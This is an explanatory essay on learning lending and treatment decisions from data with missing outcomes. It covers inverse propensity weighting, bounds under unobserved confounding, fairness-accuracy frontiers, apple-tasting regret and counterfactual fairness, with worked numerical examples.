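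*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) uses a medical example to show how a missing feature can reverse a comparison. Open surgery for kidney stones succeeded more often than a less invasive procedure, both for small stones (93% against 87%) and for large ones (73% against 69%). Its overall success rate was nevertheless lower (78% against 83%), because doctors had mostly chosen the less invasive procedure for patients with small stones, who do better with either treatment. An analyst can correct the overall comparison only because the hospital recorded the size of the stones.

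A loan officer's unrecorded impressions can distort the data, as an unrecorded stone size would, and so can applicants' own choices. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) points out that an applicant with a competing offer may turn down a loan the bank has approved. The applicant's outcome is then missing for a reason the bank doesn't observe.

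When both assumptions hold, the lender can use *inverse propensity weighting*, which counts each borrower as 1/π people, where π is the chance that the lender would accept someone with that borrower's features. Suppose 2,000 people apply, half with a long credit history and half with a short one.

| | Long credit history | Short credit history |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance of acceptance (π) | 80% | 10% |
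| Loans granted | 800 | 100 |
| Loans repaid | 720 | 60 |
| Weight of each borrower (1/π) | 1.25 | 10 |
| Weighted repayments | 900 | 600 |

Of the 900 borrowers, 780 repaid, or 87%. This overstates how many applicants would repay, because applicants with long histories are over-represented among borrowers. The weighted total is 1,500 repayments from 2,000 applicants, or 75%. The weights work because a short-history applicant has a one in ten chance of entering the data and counts as ten people if they do, so on average each applicant counts once.

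The same method can evaluate a policy that the lender has never tried, if each borrower's weight is the new chance of acceptance divided by the old one. If a repaid loan gains 100 and a default loses 400, the short-history loans in the table lost 10,000. If the lender accepted 40% of these applicants instead of 10%, each loan would count four times, and the expected loss would be 40,000. Information about declined applicants can therefore be a reason to lend less.

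The weakness of the method is its variance. If n applicants of one kind each have a chance π of acceptance, and a share p of them would repay, the weighted estimate of p has variance (p/π − p²)/n, which grows without limit as π approaches zero. For 1,000 applicants with p = 60%:

| Chance of acceptance | Expected number of loans | Weight of each borrower | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
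| 50% | 500 | 2 | 3 points |
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 8 points |
| 1% | 10 | 100 | 24 points |
| 0.1% | 1 | 1,000 | 77 points |

In the bottom row, a single repayment counts as 1,000. The estimate is 0% about 55% of the time, 100% about a third of the time, and an impossible 200% or more the rest of the time. These estimates average 60%, but none of them is close to 60%. If the lender never accepts this kind of applicant, there are no accepted applicants to weight. The method is therefore least reliable for the people whom past policy refused most often.

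### Learning from logged decisions

Online advertising suits this method because a search engine can randomise its decisions cheaply. Bottou and colleagues applied it to Bing, where an advertisement must reach a minimum score, called a reserve, to appear above the search results. For five weeks, they multiplied the reserves on part of Bing's traffic by a random number, usually between 0.52 and 1.74, and recorded 22 million result pages. They reweighted these pages to estimate how Bing would have performed with higher or lower reserves, assuming that users and advertisers did not react to the change.

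Bottou and colleagues control the variance by discarding observations whose weights exceed a limit, and they calculate how much the discarded region could have contributed to the estimate. This separates uncertainty due to a small sample from uncertainty due to the old policy rarely making the decisions of interest. Collecting more data in the same way reduces the first but hardly helps with the second, which requires changing the experiment. A lender would then need to lend to people it has mostly refused.

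Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, use logged decisions to search through a very large set of possible rules. The rule with the best estimated score may simply be the luckiest, especially if it often makes decisions that the old policy rarely made. They therefore choose the rule that minimises

estimated loss + λ√(V/n),

where V is the variance of the weighted losses, n is the number of logged decisions and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They also found a trap in the scoring. If losses are never negative, a rule that makes none of the logged decisions has an estimated loss of zero, which looks perfect. They avoid this by rescaling losses to run from −1 to 0, so that zero is the worst possible score.

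To test the method, Swaminathan and Joachims took four datasets with complete labels but showed the learner only how many labels an initial policy had guessed wrong for each item. On a dataset with 22 possible labels, the initial policy averaged 3.4 wrong labels per item. Plain weighting reduced this to 2.8 and the variance penalty to 2.2, but a model trained on the complete labels averaged only 1.2. On another dataset, the researchers gradually removed the randomness from the initial policy. The learned rule's advantage shrank until the rule did no better than the policy's most likely choices.

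The penalty might be less attractive to a lender than to a search engine. It favours rules that resemble the old policy, because the estimates for those rules are the least noisy. This makes the lender less likely to act on a few lucky loans, but also less likely to lend to groups that the old policy mostly refused.

### Bounds when the assumptions fail

If the lender assumes nothing about the applicants it declined, it can only calculate a range for the share of all applicants who would repay. Of the 1,000 short-history applicants, 60 repaid and 40 defaulted. The other 900 might all have defaulted or all have repaid, so the share is between 6% and 96%. Of the 1,000 long-history applicants, 720 repaid and 200 have no outcome, so the share is between 72% and 92%. The width of each range equals the share of applicants who did not get a loan, so recording a million more applicants under the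 same policy would not narrow it. The break-even share of 80% lies within both ranges, so the lender cannot tell from them whether it should lend to either group.

Rambachan and colleagues get narrower bounds by limiting how far declined applicants can differ from accepted ones with the same features. For example, the lender might assume that declined applicants are at least as likely to default as accepted ones, but no more than twice as likely. Among short-history borrowers, 40% defaulted, so between 40% and 80% of declined short-history applicants would default, and between 24% and 60% of all short-history applicants would repay. For long histories, the repayment range becomes 88% to 90%. A rule based only on credit history should now accept applicants with long histories and decline those with short ones. The decision about long histories would change only if declined applicants were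 more than six times as likely to default as accepted ones. The lender can't prove that they aren't, but it can judge whether a factor of six is plausible.

Other evidence can supply the limits. A bank may know whether a declined applicant later defaulted on a credit card, and may assume that card defaults match loan defaults as often for declined applicants as for accepted ones. Assigning applications to loan officers at random also helps. An officer who accepts 70% of short-history applicants leaves a range of possible default rates only 30 points wide, and this range applies to all short-history applicants because random assignment gives every officer a similar mix.

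Rambachan and colleagues applied the method to 372,346 personal loan applications to Commonwealth Bank of Australia from 2017 to 2019. About a third led to a loan, and 2% of those loans defaulted within five months. The researchers assumed that unfunded applicants were up to twice as likely to default as funded ones, and built a cautious credit score from the highest default risks consistent with that assumption. If the bank funded only the least risky third of applications, switching to this score would change its decision on 10.1% of applications.

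They also evaluated an ordinary score trained only on funded loans. Its mean squared prediction error was 0.143 if unfunded applicants resembled funded ones, and between 0.138 and 0.182 if unfunded applicants were up to twice as likely to default. These errors are oddly high, since predicting that nobody defaults would give an error of only 0.02 on loans with a 2% default rate. The differences between assumptions are therefore more informative than the errors themselves.

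The error was 0.169 for applicants with below-median incomes and 0.136 for those with above-median incomes. To rule out such a gap, a researcher would have to argue that unfunded applicants were at least 1.69 times as likely to default. But the gap disappears when the measure is how well the score ranks people. The probability that the score rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer was 0.616 for the lower-income group and 0.603 for the higher-income group. In this case, the choice of measure affects the conclusion about fairness at least as much as the missing outcomes do.

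### The fairness-accuracy frontier

The claim is that learning from unrealised outcomes can produce a rule that is both more accurate and fairer. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, by Liu, Molinari and Velez, defines when this is possible. One rule dominates another if it is at least as accurate for each group, has no larger a gap between the groups, and is strictly better on at least one of these measures. The *fairness-accuracy frontier* is the set of results from rules that no other rule dominates. A lender can therefore improve both accuracy and fairness, without reducing accuracy for either group, only if its current rule's results lie inside the frontier.

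This standard is hard to meet. In the earlier example of 200 applicants, accepting everybody raised overall accuracy and closed the gaps between groups, but it does not dominate the old policy because accuracy for the majority fell from 84% to 80%.

The frontier depends on the true outcomes and the features available to the rule. Learning how declined applicants would have behaved can help a lender find a rule closer to the frontier, but does not move it. Recording a more informative feature can move it. A lender already on the frontier cannot improve both accuracy and fairness using outcome data alone, even if that data is complete.

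Missing outcomes make it hard to tell whether a rule is on the frontier, because both its error rates and the frontier depend on them. Liu, Molinari and Velez solve this by assuming that the current rule is right about every applicant whose outcome is missing, so those it would decline are counted as defaulters and those it would accept as repayers. If another rule is still more accurate for both groups under this assumption, it is more accurate for both whatever the missing outcomes are. When the data show that the current rule is not on the frontier, they construct an alternative that is more accurate for both groups in this way and has no larger a disparity between them. They also prove that no other rule that is at least as fair can guarantee both groups a larger gain in accuracy.

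In a simple example, a bank's rule accepts applicants with long credit histories and declines those with short ones. Sixty percent of minority applicants and 40% of majority applicants have short histories, so the rule would accept 40% of the minority and 60% of the majority. But loan officers often overrode it. In each group, they accepted 80% of short-history applicants, and 75% of those accepted repaid. At least 60% of all short-history applicants would therefore repay, even if everyone the officers declined would have defaulted. Accepting them all would be right at least 60% of the time, and declining them all at most 40%. Compared with the bank's rule, accepting everybody is at least 12 percentage points more accurate for the minority and at least 8 for the majority, and it closes the gap in selection rates.

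The theorem applies only when outcomes are binary, classification error measures accuracy, and *statistical parity*, another name for demographic parity, measures fairness. Selection rates depend only on whom a rule accepts, so missing outcomes affect only accuracy. But classification error ignores the size of a lender's gains and losses. In the example, between 60% and 80% of short-history applicants would repay, and the bank needs 80% to repay to break even. The alternative rule is more accurate and fairer whatever the missing outcomes are, but the bank at best breaks even by lending to all of these applicants.

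The theorem doesn't require selection on observables, but it needs data on applicants of every kind, including some who repaid and some who defaulted. A bank that always followed its own rule would have no outcomes for the applicants the rule declines, so the data must come from other decisions, such as the officers' overrides. The statistical procedure for testing a rule on a finite sample under these conditions is still being developed. For data that satisfy both selection on observables and overlap, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* uses inverse propensity weighting to estimate the frontier for any choice of losses. A regulator could use such methods where a rule's legality depends on the alternatives to it. In American employment law, for example, a selection practice that disadvantages a group can be unlawful if another would serve the employer's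 legitimate interests with less discriminatory impact.

### The price of learning from one's own decisions

Under the paper's conditions, a rule that decides a meaningful share of cases at random cannot be on the frontier. A lender that learns by deciding cases at random therefore makes worse decisions today in order to make better ones later. *Regret* is the total amount by which a learning system falls short of the best rule it could have followed from the start.

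Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992), in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*, studied the kind of partial feedback a lender gets, where the learner sees the outcome only after accepting. The name suggests someone sorting apples who can tell whether an apple is good only by biting into it.

Suppose one kind of applicant always repays, every other kind always defaults, and the lender doesn't know which is which. With full feedback, it can decline everyone until it learns that a declined applicant would have repaid, so it makes one mistake. If it sees outcomes only for the loans it makes, it never learns this and repeats the mistake whenever that kind of applicant returns. With ten kinds, it could try each once and have at most nine defaults. With thousands of kinds, it does better accepting unfamiliar applicants at random, with probability 1/√T, where T is the total number of applicants.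 It then expects at most about √T defaults, and expects to turn away the good kind about √T times before giving one of them a loan. For 10,000 applicants, that is up to about 200 mistakes, compared with one under full feedback.

*Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) proves that this pattern is general. When some rule in the learner's set is never wrong, and cases may arrive in the worst order for the learner, the number of mistakes with full feedback either stays below a constant or grows in proportion to T. Under apple tasting, there is also an intermediate class of problems in which mistakes grow as √T. If every rule is sometimes wrong, regret grows at roughly √T even with full feedback, and the same measure of the rule set's complexity governs regret under apple tasting. Partial feedback therefore changes the growth rate most when some rule is never wrong.

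Earlier learners for this problem relied on randomness, except in degenerate cases. A lender may be reluctant to use randomness in loan decisions, and *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) shows that it doesn't have to. When a perfect rule exists, a deterministic learner can keep its mistakes to about √(T log T) for any set of rules of fixed complexity. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) finds that letting the learner choose the order of cases adds a class of problems in which mistakes grow no faster than log T. A lender could choose the order if it had a backlog of applications, but not if it had to answer each applicant on arrival.

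Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2019), in *Equal Opportunity in Online Classification with Partial Feedback*, add a fairness requirement. Applicants arrive at random from a fixed population, and the lender's policy must treat groups almost equally at every step, measured mainly by false-positive rates. This requirement applies to the whole population, not just to people in the lender's repayment records. The results also hold for false-negative rates, and therefore for equality of opportunity.

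Their algorithm begins by accepting everybody for a number of rounds proportional to √T. This is perfectly fair by their measure, since the acceptance rate is 100% in both groups, and it produces data without selective labels. The algorithm uses these data to exclude policies that look too unequal, then runs a bandit method on the rest. A bandit method needs to observe the cost of each decision it makes, but the cost of declining someone can't be observed if it depends on whether they would have repaid. One solution is to subtract 1 from the cost of both decisions whenever the applicant would have repaid. Declining then always costs 0, while accepting costs −1 for a repayer and 1 for a defaulter. Subtracting the same amount from both decisions doesn't change the comparison between them, which is also why two-sided profit gives the same rule as realised profit. The conversion at most doubles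 the regret bound.

Regret is about √T compared with the best policy that meets a chosen fairness target, and the gap between groups exceeds that target by at most about T^(−1/4). A lender that wants a smaller excess has to accept more regret. For any a between 1/4 and 1/2, the regret is about T^(2a) and the excess is about T^(−a).

| | 10,000 applicants | 1,000,000 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Regret with a = 1/4 | 100 mistakes | 1,000 mistakes |
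| Extra gap with a = 1/4 | 10 points | 3.2 points |
| Regret with a = 1/3 | 464 mistakes | 10,000 mistakes |
| Extra gap with a = 1/3 | 4.6 points | 1 point |

No algorithm can achieve a better trade-off in general. The proof uses two almost identical populations and two accurate rules, only one of which is fair. Until the lender has seen enough outcomes to tell the populations apart, it can stay fair only by relying heavily on accepting or declining everybody, and both are inaccurate. A simpler method accepts everybody for about T^(2/3) rounds, then keeps to the best fair policy, and this achieves the trade-off for a = 1/3. The bandit phase therefore improves the growth rate only for a lender that tolerates a larger gap in return for fewer mistakes.

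The table leaves out large constants and logarithmic factors. One error term in the proof by Bechavod and colleagues is above 27 mistakes per applicant after a million applicants, although a lender can make at most one mistake per applicant. The result describes how costs grow and does not predict a particular lender's costs. It also counts both kinds of mistake equally. In the 200-applicant example, exploring by accepting everybody would leave the lender 9,000 worse off than its existing policy.

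How much exploration is worthwhile depends on how much the lender values the future. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) studies a single kind of applicant with an unknown repayment rate. Suppose a lender has made four loans to such applicants and three were repaid. If it estimates the repayment rate at 75%, it expects to lose 25 on the next loan, so a lender that considers only that loan will decline. But it could make the loan, make another if the borrower repays, and continue only if both repay. The chance that both repay is 0.75 × 0.8 = 60%. The estimated repayment rate would then be 5/6, and each further loan would earn about 17 on average. If the lender gives each applicant 1% less weight than the one before, the plan is worth about 955 on average. If it gives each applicant half the weight of the one before, the plan loses 20 on average.

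Wei proves that, when the lender values the future less than the present, its best policy is to accept applicants as long as their estimated repayment rate is above a threshold. The threshold starts below the break-even share and rises towards it as evidence accumulates, so the lender is more lenient when it knows less. But once the estimate falls below the threshold, the lender stops lending for good, because it gets no new information that could raise the estimate. In the plan above, a group in which 85% would repay, enough to be profitable, still has a 28% chance of being permanently excluded because of a default on either of the two trial loans. The optimal policy for the lender can therefore leave a creditworthy group without loans.

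The answer changes if the lender cares only about its average profit over an unlimited future. Losses from a few bad loans then have no effect on the average, while wrongly excluding a profitable group would reduce it permanently. Wei proves that the best policies in this case always give applicants some chance of acceptance, however poor the record so far. Kilbertus and colleagues also recommend policies that keep exploring, because a lender using a fixed cut-off may never correct its mistakes.

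## Experiments that compare a person with the same person in another group

The supervised study that Lee and colleagues cite for gains in both performance and fairness is *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024). It examines how accurate a prediction can be if it has to stay the same when a person's group changes, and does not try to predict how declined applicants would have behaved.

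Kusner and colleagues, who introduced this requirement as counterfactual fairness, suggested several ways to meet it. A model can use only features that a person's group does not influence, but there may be none, since gender can affect features as different as salary and test scores. Or an analyst can estimate the traits, such as ability, that influence the features, and predict from those traits. Researchers had found that methods like these increase prediction error but did not know how much of the increase was unavoidable. Zhou and colleagues worked out the unavoidable amount for one class of causal models.

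### Averaging the predictions for a person and their counterpart

Let A be a person's group, coded 0 or 1, and U their unobserved traits. Together these determine the recorded features X, such as a test score. The outcome Y may depend on all three. Zhou and colleagues make two assumptions:

- *Independence*: U has the same distribution in both groups.
- *Invertibility*: anyone who knows a person's group and features can work out U exactly.

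If invertibility holds, each person has exactly one *counterpart*, who has the same U but belongs to the other group. The assumption fails if two women with different abilities can have identical records.

The method, called plug-in counterfactual fairness, starts with an ordinary model φ that may use the person's group. It computes the features x′ that the person would have had in the other group, a′, and then averages the two predictions, weighting each by that group's share of the population:

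p(a)φ(x, a) + p(a′)φ(x′, a′).

A person and their counterpart always get the same result, even if φ is a bad model, because the formula combines the same two predictions with the same weights. Zhou and colleagues also prove that if φ is the best possible predictor, the average is the most accurate rule that satisfies counterfactual fairness. Fairness requires a single prediction for both members of a pair, and the number with the lowest expected squared error is the weighted mean of their expected outcomes. The same average is also best for *cross-entropy*, which penalises a model for giving a low probability to what happens.

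In one simulation, a test score is X = A + U, where A is the person's group (0 or 1) and U is their ability, so people in group 1 score one point higher than equally able people in group 0. The outcome is Y = X + U + noise, where U and the noise each have mean 0 and variance 1. The best ordinary prediction is 2X − A. Someone in group 1 with U = 0.5 scores 1.5 and gets a prediction of 2. The same person in group 0 would score 0.5 and get a prediction of 1. If the groups are the same size, the fair prediction in both cases is 1.5.

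### The cost in accuracy

For squared error, Zhou and colleagues prove that the fair rule's expected error exceeds that of the best ordinary rule by

σ²_A · E[(E[Y | U, A = 1] − E[Y | U, A = 0])²].

Here σ²_A is the variance of group membership, which is 1/4 when the groups are the same size. The expression in square brackets is the squared difference in expected outcome between a person and their counterpart. In the example this difference is always 1, so fairness adds 0.25 to the error. The table compares the fair rule with some alternatives. The last column is the *total effect*, the average change in a person's prediction when their group changes. Zhou and colleagues use it to measure unfairness.

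| Rule | Mean squared error | Total effect |
|---|---|---|
| Best rule using test score and group | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Best rule using test score only | about 1.20 | about 1.8 |
| Fair average | 1.25 | 0 |
| Same prediction for everyone | 5.25 | 0 |

Removing group membership from the inputs makes this model less fair, because it can no longer separate real ability from the extra point that group 1 gets.

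Making predictions fair raises the cross-entropy by I(A; Y | U), the *conditional mutual information*, which measures how much more we learn about the outcome from a person's group when we already know U. Suppose a lender has 100 male and 100 female applicants with the same U, and 92% of the men would repay compared with 72% of the women. The fair prediction is an 82% chance of repayment for everyone, which raises the cross-entropy from 0.436 to 0.471.

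The lender from the earlier examples breaks even when 80% of borrowers repay. With the ordinary predictions, it would lend only to the men and earn 6,000. With the fair prediction, it would lend to everyone and earn 2,000. But if the repayment rates were 88% for men and 68% for women, the fair prediction would be 78%, and the lender would decline everyone. Its profit would fall from 4,000 to zero, and the women would still have no loans.

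Women might repay less often than men with the same traits because of how others treat them. For example, Lee and colleagues suggest that discrimination in the job market may increase women's actual credit risk. They let the decision-maker choose which inequalities to correct. The formulas show how much accuracy this correction loses when accuracy is measured against outcomes that discrimination helped to produce. The loss is zero only if people with the same U have the same expected outcome in both groups, in which case the best ordinary rule is already fair. So under these assumptions, no fair rule can be more accurate than the best ordinary one.

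### Tests on simulated people

Zhou and colleagues ran four simulations, two that predicted a number and two that predicted a yes-or-no outcome. When the methods had access to everyone's true counterpart, the plug-in method and the earlier methods that guarantee fairness all had a total effect of zero. The plug-in method had the lowest error of these, but the ordinary model had a lower error.

Because group and U are independent, the fair average equals E[Y | U], which a model that predicts from U alone would also learn with unlimited data. The plug-in method's advantage over earlier methods must therefore come from learning better from limited data. It probably does so because it averages two predictions, which cancels some of the noise in each.

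An analyst has to estimate the counterparts. Zhou and colleagues prove that if each estimate is within ε of the truth, and the best predictor changes by at most L for each unit of change in the features, the total effect is at most Lε. In the test-score example L is 2, so counterparts that are wrong by up to 0.1 points could cause a total effect of up to 0.2 and increase the error by up to 0.11. When the researchers added random errors to the counterparts, every fair method got worse, especially on fairness, but the plug-in method remained the best. When they added a small constant error instead, the earlier methods were fairer than the plug-in method but still less accurate. This is probably because a constant error shifts the estimate of U equally for a person and their counterpart, so a model that uses only U still treats them alike.

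A model trained on real people may also predict badly for estimated counterparts, who can look unlike anyone in the data. Zhou and colleagues therefore add the counterparts to the training set and give each one the outcome of the real person it came from. In the example, real people in group 1 with a test score of 1.5 have outcomes that average 2, and the added counterparts with the same score have copied outcomes that average 1. The model learns to predict an outcome of 1.5, the fair value.

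Zhou and colleagues tested this version on data about law students, with gender as the group and first-year grades as the outcome. Nobody knows how a real student would have done as a member of the other sex, so they fitted a generative model to the data and used it to simulate students along with their counterparts. The prediction methods had to estimate the counterparts, and the researchers used the simulated ones only for scoring. The new method had lower error and a smaller total effect than two earlier fair methods. The ordinary model had the lowest error and the worst fairness. Blending its predictions with the new method's gave a range of compromises, each with lower error than the earlier methods at the same level of fairness. Results were similar on simulated data based on Adult, a standard income dataset. All these results are presented as graphs without error bars, so it is hard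 to judge how reliable the smaller differences are.

### What this means for unrealised outcomes

In the study, the method is both more accurate and fairer only when compared with earlier methods designed to be fair. It is fairer but less accurate than an ordinary model, which a lender would probably be using. Zhou and colleagues prove that some loss of accuracy is unavoidable whenever group affects the outcome among people with the same U.

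The experiments also contain no unrealised outcomes in the lender's sense, because they change a person's group but not the decision about that person. Everyone in the training data has a recorded outcome, and the added counterparts have copies of those outcomes, so the model learns nothing about what would have happened under another decision. The law-school data cover only admitted students, and the method does not try to estimate grades for rejected applicants.

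This is easy to miss because Zhou and colleagues call their training objective "counterfactual risk minimization", a name Swaminathan and Joachims also use for their unrelated method of learning from logged decisions. Swaminathan and Joachims' method is much closer to the lender's problem.

### Later work on the trade-off

*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the assumption that each person has exactly one counterpart. In its model, a student's features also depend on chance, such as a distracting neighbour during homework. Counterfactual fairness then requires predictions for students of equal ability to have the same distribution in each group. The most accurate fair rule ranks each student among those of the same group and ability, then averages the predictions that students at that rank would get in each group.

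Generali Lince and colleagues also calculate how much accuracy is lost when a rule is only partly fair. A rule that blends the ordinary and fair predictions equally removes three-quarters of the unfairness and has a quarter of the fair rule's extra error. This could suit an organisation that cannot accept the full loss of accuracy. Learning the fair rule takes a lot of data. The learned rule's error approaches the best achievable level at a rate of about n^(−1/3), where n is the sample size, so halving the gap takes about eight times as much data. They prove that no method can improve on this rate in general.

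They tested their method on records of more than 21,000 students at 163 American law schools, comparing black and white students. They estimated ability in two ways, with a causal model they specified and with a neural network. The table shows the error and unfairness for each as multiples of the ordinary model's.

| Method | Error, causal model | Unfairness, causal model | Error, neural network | Unfairness, neural network |
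|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict from ability only | 1.086 | 0.0015 | 1.003 | 0.4 |
| Equalise overall predictions across groups | 1.052 | 0.088 | 1.024 | 16.6 |
| Generali Lince and colleagues | 1.054 | 0.0091 | 1.002 | 0.2 |

Every fair method had a higher error than the ordinary model, though sometimes by less than 1%. The unfairness scores varied much more, depending on which estimate of ability was used. With the causal model, equalising overall predictions removed 91% of the unfairness, but with the neural network, doing so made it more than 16 times worse.

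*FairPFN* (2025) describes a fairness model for tabular data. On two real datasets, its accuracy was comparable to that of an unconstrained model, and the average effect of group on its predictions was below 0.01. This is compatible with the theorem if group had little effect on the outcomes. But a small average effect does not guarantee fairness to individuals. If changing group would raise half of the predictions by 10 points and lower the other half by 10 points, the average effect would be zero.

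Fairness can also make predictions less precise. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (Guldogan, Sarna and colleagues, 2025) studies *prediction sets*, ranges that contain the true outcome with a chosen probability. Its method measures how poorly each possible outcome fits the predictions for the person and for the counterpart, then averages the two measures, so both people get the same range. It relies on the same independence and invertibility assumptions as the plug-in method. In the test-score example, an ordinary 90% range is 3.29 points wide, and the fair one would be about 3.68. Merging the two people's ordinary ranges would also be fair, but the merged range would be 4.29 points wide and contain the true outcome about 95% of the time, rather than the intended 90%.

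### The problem of checking a counterpart

Nobody can observe a person's counterpart in another group. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that methods for counterfactual fairness are difficult to validate because counterparts are hard to obtain in most applications.

A change to the test-score example shows how much the choice of causal model can matter. Suppose U follows a normal distribution, and X equals U in group 0 and 1 − U in group 1. Test scores then have the same distribution in each group as in the original model, and the outcome can still depend on score and group in the same way. Both models satisfy independence and invertibility, and no amount of data on groups, scores and outcomes could distinguish them. But the person in group 1 who scored 1.5 now has a counterpart who scored −0.5, instead of 0.5 in the original model, and the fair prediction for that person drops from 1.5 to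 0.5. Under the new model, the fair prediction is 0.5 for everyone, and the mean squared error rises from 1.25 to 5.25.

Most researchers would reject the new model because it pairs high scorers in one group with low scorers in the other. That may be sensible, but it is a judgment about how the world works, not a finding from the data. Kher and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Counterfactually Fair Models via Improved Generation with Neural Causal Models*, say that data do not identify the distribution of counterparts in the vast majority of cases. Their method favours counterparts as similar as possible to the real person, which rules out strange pairings but could also understate the effects of belonging to a group.

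Measures of unfairness also depend on the causal model. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) describes one that counts how often decisions switch between people and their counterparts. For a lender, it would give the share of declined applicants whose counterparts the lender's model would accept, and the share of accepted applicants whose counterparts it would decline. These shares are easier to interpret than a total effect, but a different causal model would produce different counterparts and could change both.

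### Repeated decisions about the same person

*Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) extends counterfactual fairness to decisions that affect a person's later circumstances. Its main example is PowerED, a trial that aimed to reduce opioid misuse. Each week, a reinforcement learning system used a patient's reports of pain and opioid use to choose whether they would get a short automated call, a longer recorded call or a 20-minute call with a counsellor. Wang and colleagues cite research suggesting that Hispanic Americans often report fewer pain conditions for cultural reasons. A system that relied on these reports might therefore give Hispanic patients fewer counsellor calls, even if it had no data on ethnicity.

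The method estimates what each patient would have reported in the other group. If women report an average pain score of 5 in the first week and men report 6, a woman who reports 4 has a male counterpart who reports 5. For each later week, the method uses their previous reports and the call the patient received to predict a report for each of them. It then adds the difference between the patient's actual and predicted reports to the counterpart's prediction. The system uses both reports to make its decision, so it would treat the patient and the counterpart alike.

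This calculation holds past calls fixed. If a patient got too few counsellor calls in March because of her ethnicity, the method is meant to treat her fairly from April onwards but does not compensate her for March. Wang and colleagues note that a stricter definition would require this compensation and would reduce the best achievable results.

The method also assumes that personal deviations are the same size in both groups, which may be wrong if one group's reports vary more. In *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) instead assume that a person would keep the same rank in the other group. A woman whose pain report is at the 70th percentile for women with her history would, as a man, be at the 70th percentile for men with the corresponding history. This assumption is weaker, but it still rules out the reversed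 test-score model, which data on scores and outcomes cannot do.

In both teams' simulations, making decisions fairer reduced the reward. The policy that used all the data, including group, had the highest total reward in each study. Zhang and colleagues' method was fairer than every alternative except choosing at random, but it earned less reward than both the full policy and one that ignored group.

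Both teams also analysed the records of 207 PowerED patients over 12 weeks. The weekly reward was 7 minus the patient's self-reported risk score for opioid use. A policy's *value* is its estimated total reward, with later weeks counting for less. The table gives Zhang and colleagues' results. The first number in each cell is the share of decisions that would change if the patient's group changed, and the second is the policy's value.

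| Policy | Education | Ethnicity | Sex | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses all data, including group | 45%; 57.25 | 46%; 57.26 | 66%; 57.49 | 35%; 57.35 |
| Ignores group | 17%; 57.38 | 17%; 57.36 | 6%; 57.49 | 13%; 57.47 |
| Wang and colleagues | 14%; 57.28 | 18%; 57.19 | 7%; 57.37 | 10%; 57.36 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 11%; 57.27 | 10%; 57.26 | 9%; 57.28 | 10%; 57.41 |
| Random | 0%; 57.04 | 0%; 56.92 | 0%; 57.02 | 0%; 57.04 |

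The data are too noisy to show whether fairness reduced the benefit to patients, increased it or made no difference. For education and age, Zhang and colleagues' policy appears both fairer and more valuable than the full policy, which used all the data, but the values differ by only 0.02 and 0.06, and the standard deviation across repeated analyses was at least 0.5. Even random calls had values only about 0.2 to 0.5 lower than the full policy.

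The reductions in unfairness are much larger, but they depend on estimated counterparts. Wang and colleagues calculated their scores with a generative model and found that changing a patient's education would change 6% of their method's decisions. Zhang and colleagues got 14% with their own implementation of that method. They scored every policy using counterparts from the rank-matching procedure that their own method uses, which may favour their method. They acknowledge that the accuracy of the scores depends on the quality of the estimated counterparts.

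## Supervised experiments that fill in missing outcomes

The experiments by Zhou and colleagues contained no unrealised outcomes. Other researchers have come closer to the lender's problem by training models on fixed data in which some outcomes are missing or wrong. Some hide or alter part of a complete set of records, so they know the true outcomes. Others work with records that have real gaps and can check a model's predictions only indirectly.

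### Why a correct fix can look like a mistake

The crudest way to fill in missing outcomes is to record them all as failures. For example, a lender might have 100 majority and 100 minority applicants. In each group, 50 people have strong applications, of whom 45 would repay, and 50 have weak ones, of whom 10 would repay. Loan officers lend to all 50 strong applicants in the majority group but only 20 in the minority group, 18 of whom repay. They decline everyone else. The lender's database shows a 1 for each repaid loan and a 0 for everyone else.

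In this database, 90% of strong applicants from the majority group appear to repay, but only 36% of those from the minority group do, because 30 of the latter never got a loan and count as defaulters. As before, a repaid loan earns 100 and a default loses 400. A model that learns from these labels and knows each applicant's group would therefore accept only the strong applicants from the majority. A corrected model that estimates a 90% repayment rate for strong applicants in both groups would accept all of them.

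| | Model trained on the database | Corrected model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on recorded outcomes | 88.5% | 81.5% |
| Accuracy on true outcomes | 65% | 85% |
| Majority repayers accepted | 82% | 82% |
| Minority repayers accepted | 0% | 82% |
| Lender's profit | 2,500 | 5,000 |

The correction makes the model more accurate, fairer and more profitable. But an analyst who measured its accuracy against the database would conclude that making the model fairer had lowered its accuracy by 7 points, because by the database's labels, accepting any of the 30 people the officers rejected is a mistake.

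The result depends on how many of those 30 people would repay. The example assumes 27. The corrected model is more accurate than the old one if more than 7 would repay, but it earns more money only if more than 22 would. The database is the same however many would repay, so it cannot be used to check whether the correction is right.

Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, ran experiments on this kind of error, which they call *label bias*. They used simulated datasets and the COMPAS data on American defendants. They treated the COMPAS records of who reoffended within two years as the truth, then altered some labels in a way that depended on group. No outcomes were missing, so they could score each model on both the altered and the original labels. They measured accuracy with F1, which combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are right with the share of true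 positives it finds.

Fairer models sometimes had lower F1 scores when measured against the altered labels, as earlier studies had found. Against the original labels, they were more accurate than an ordinary model, and their advantage grew as the researchers added more label bias. These results rely on the assumption that true outcomes are unrelated to group, which Wick and colleagues call "we're all equal". The COMPAS data do not satisfy this assumption, so the researchers removed some defendants until the data did. When they kept everyone, enforcing equal selection rates reduced accuracy even on the original labels when label bias was small, and improved it only when label bias was large.

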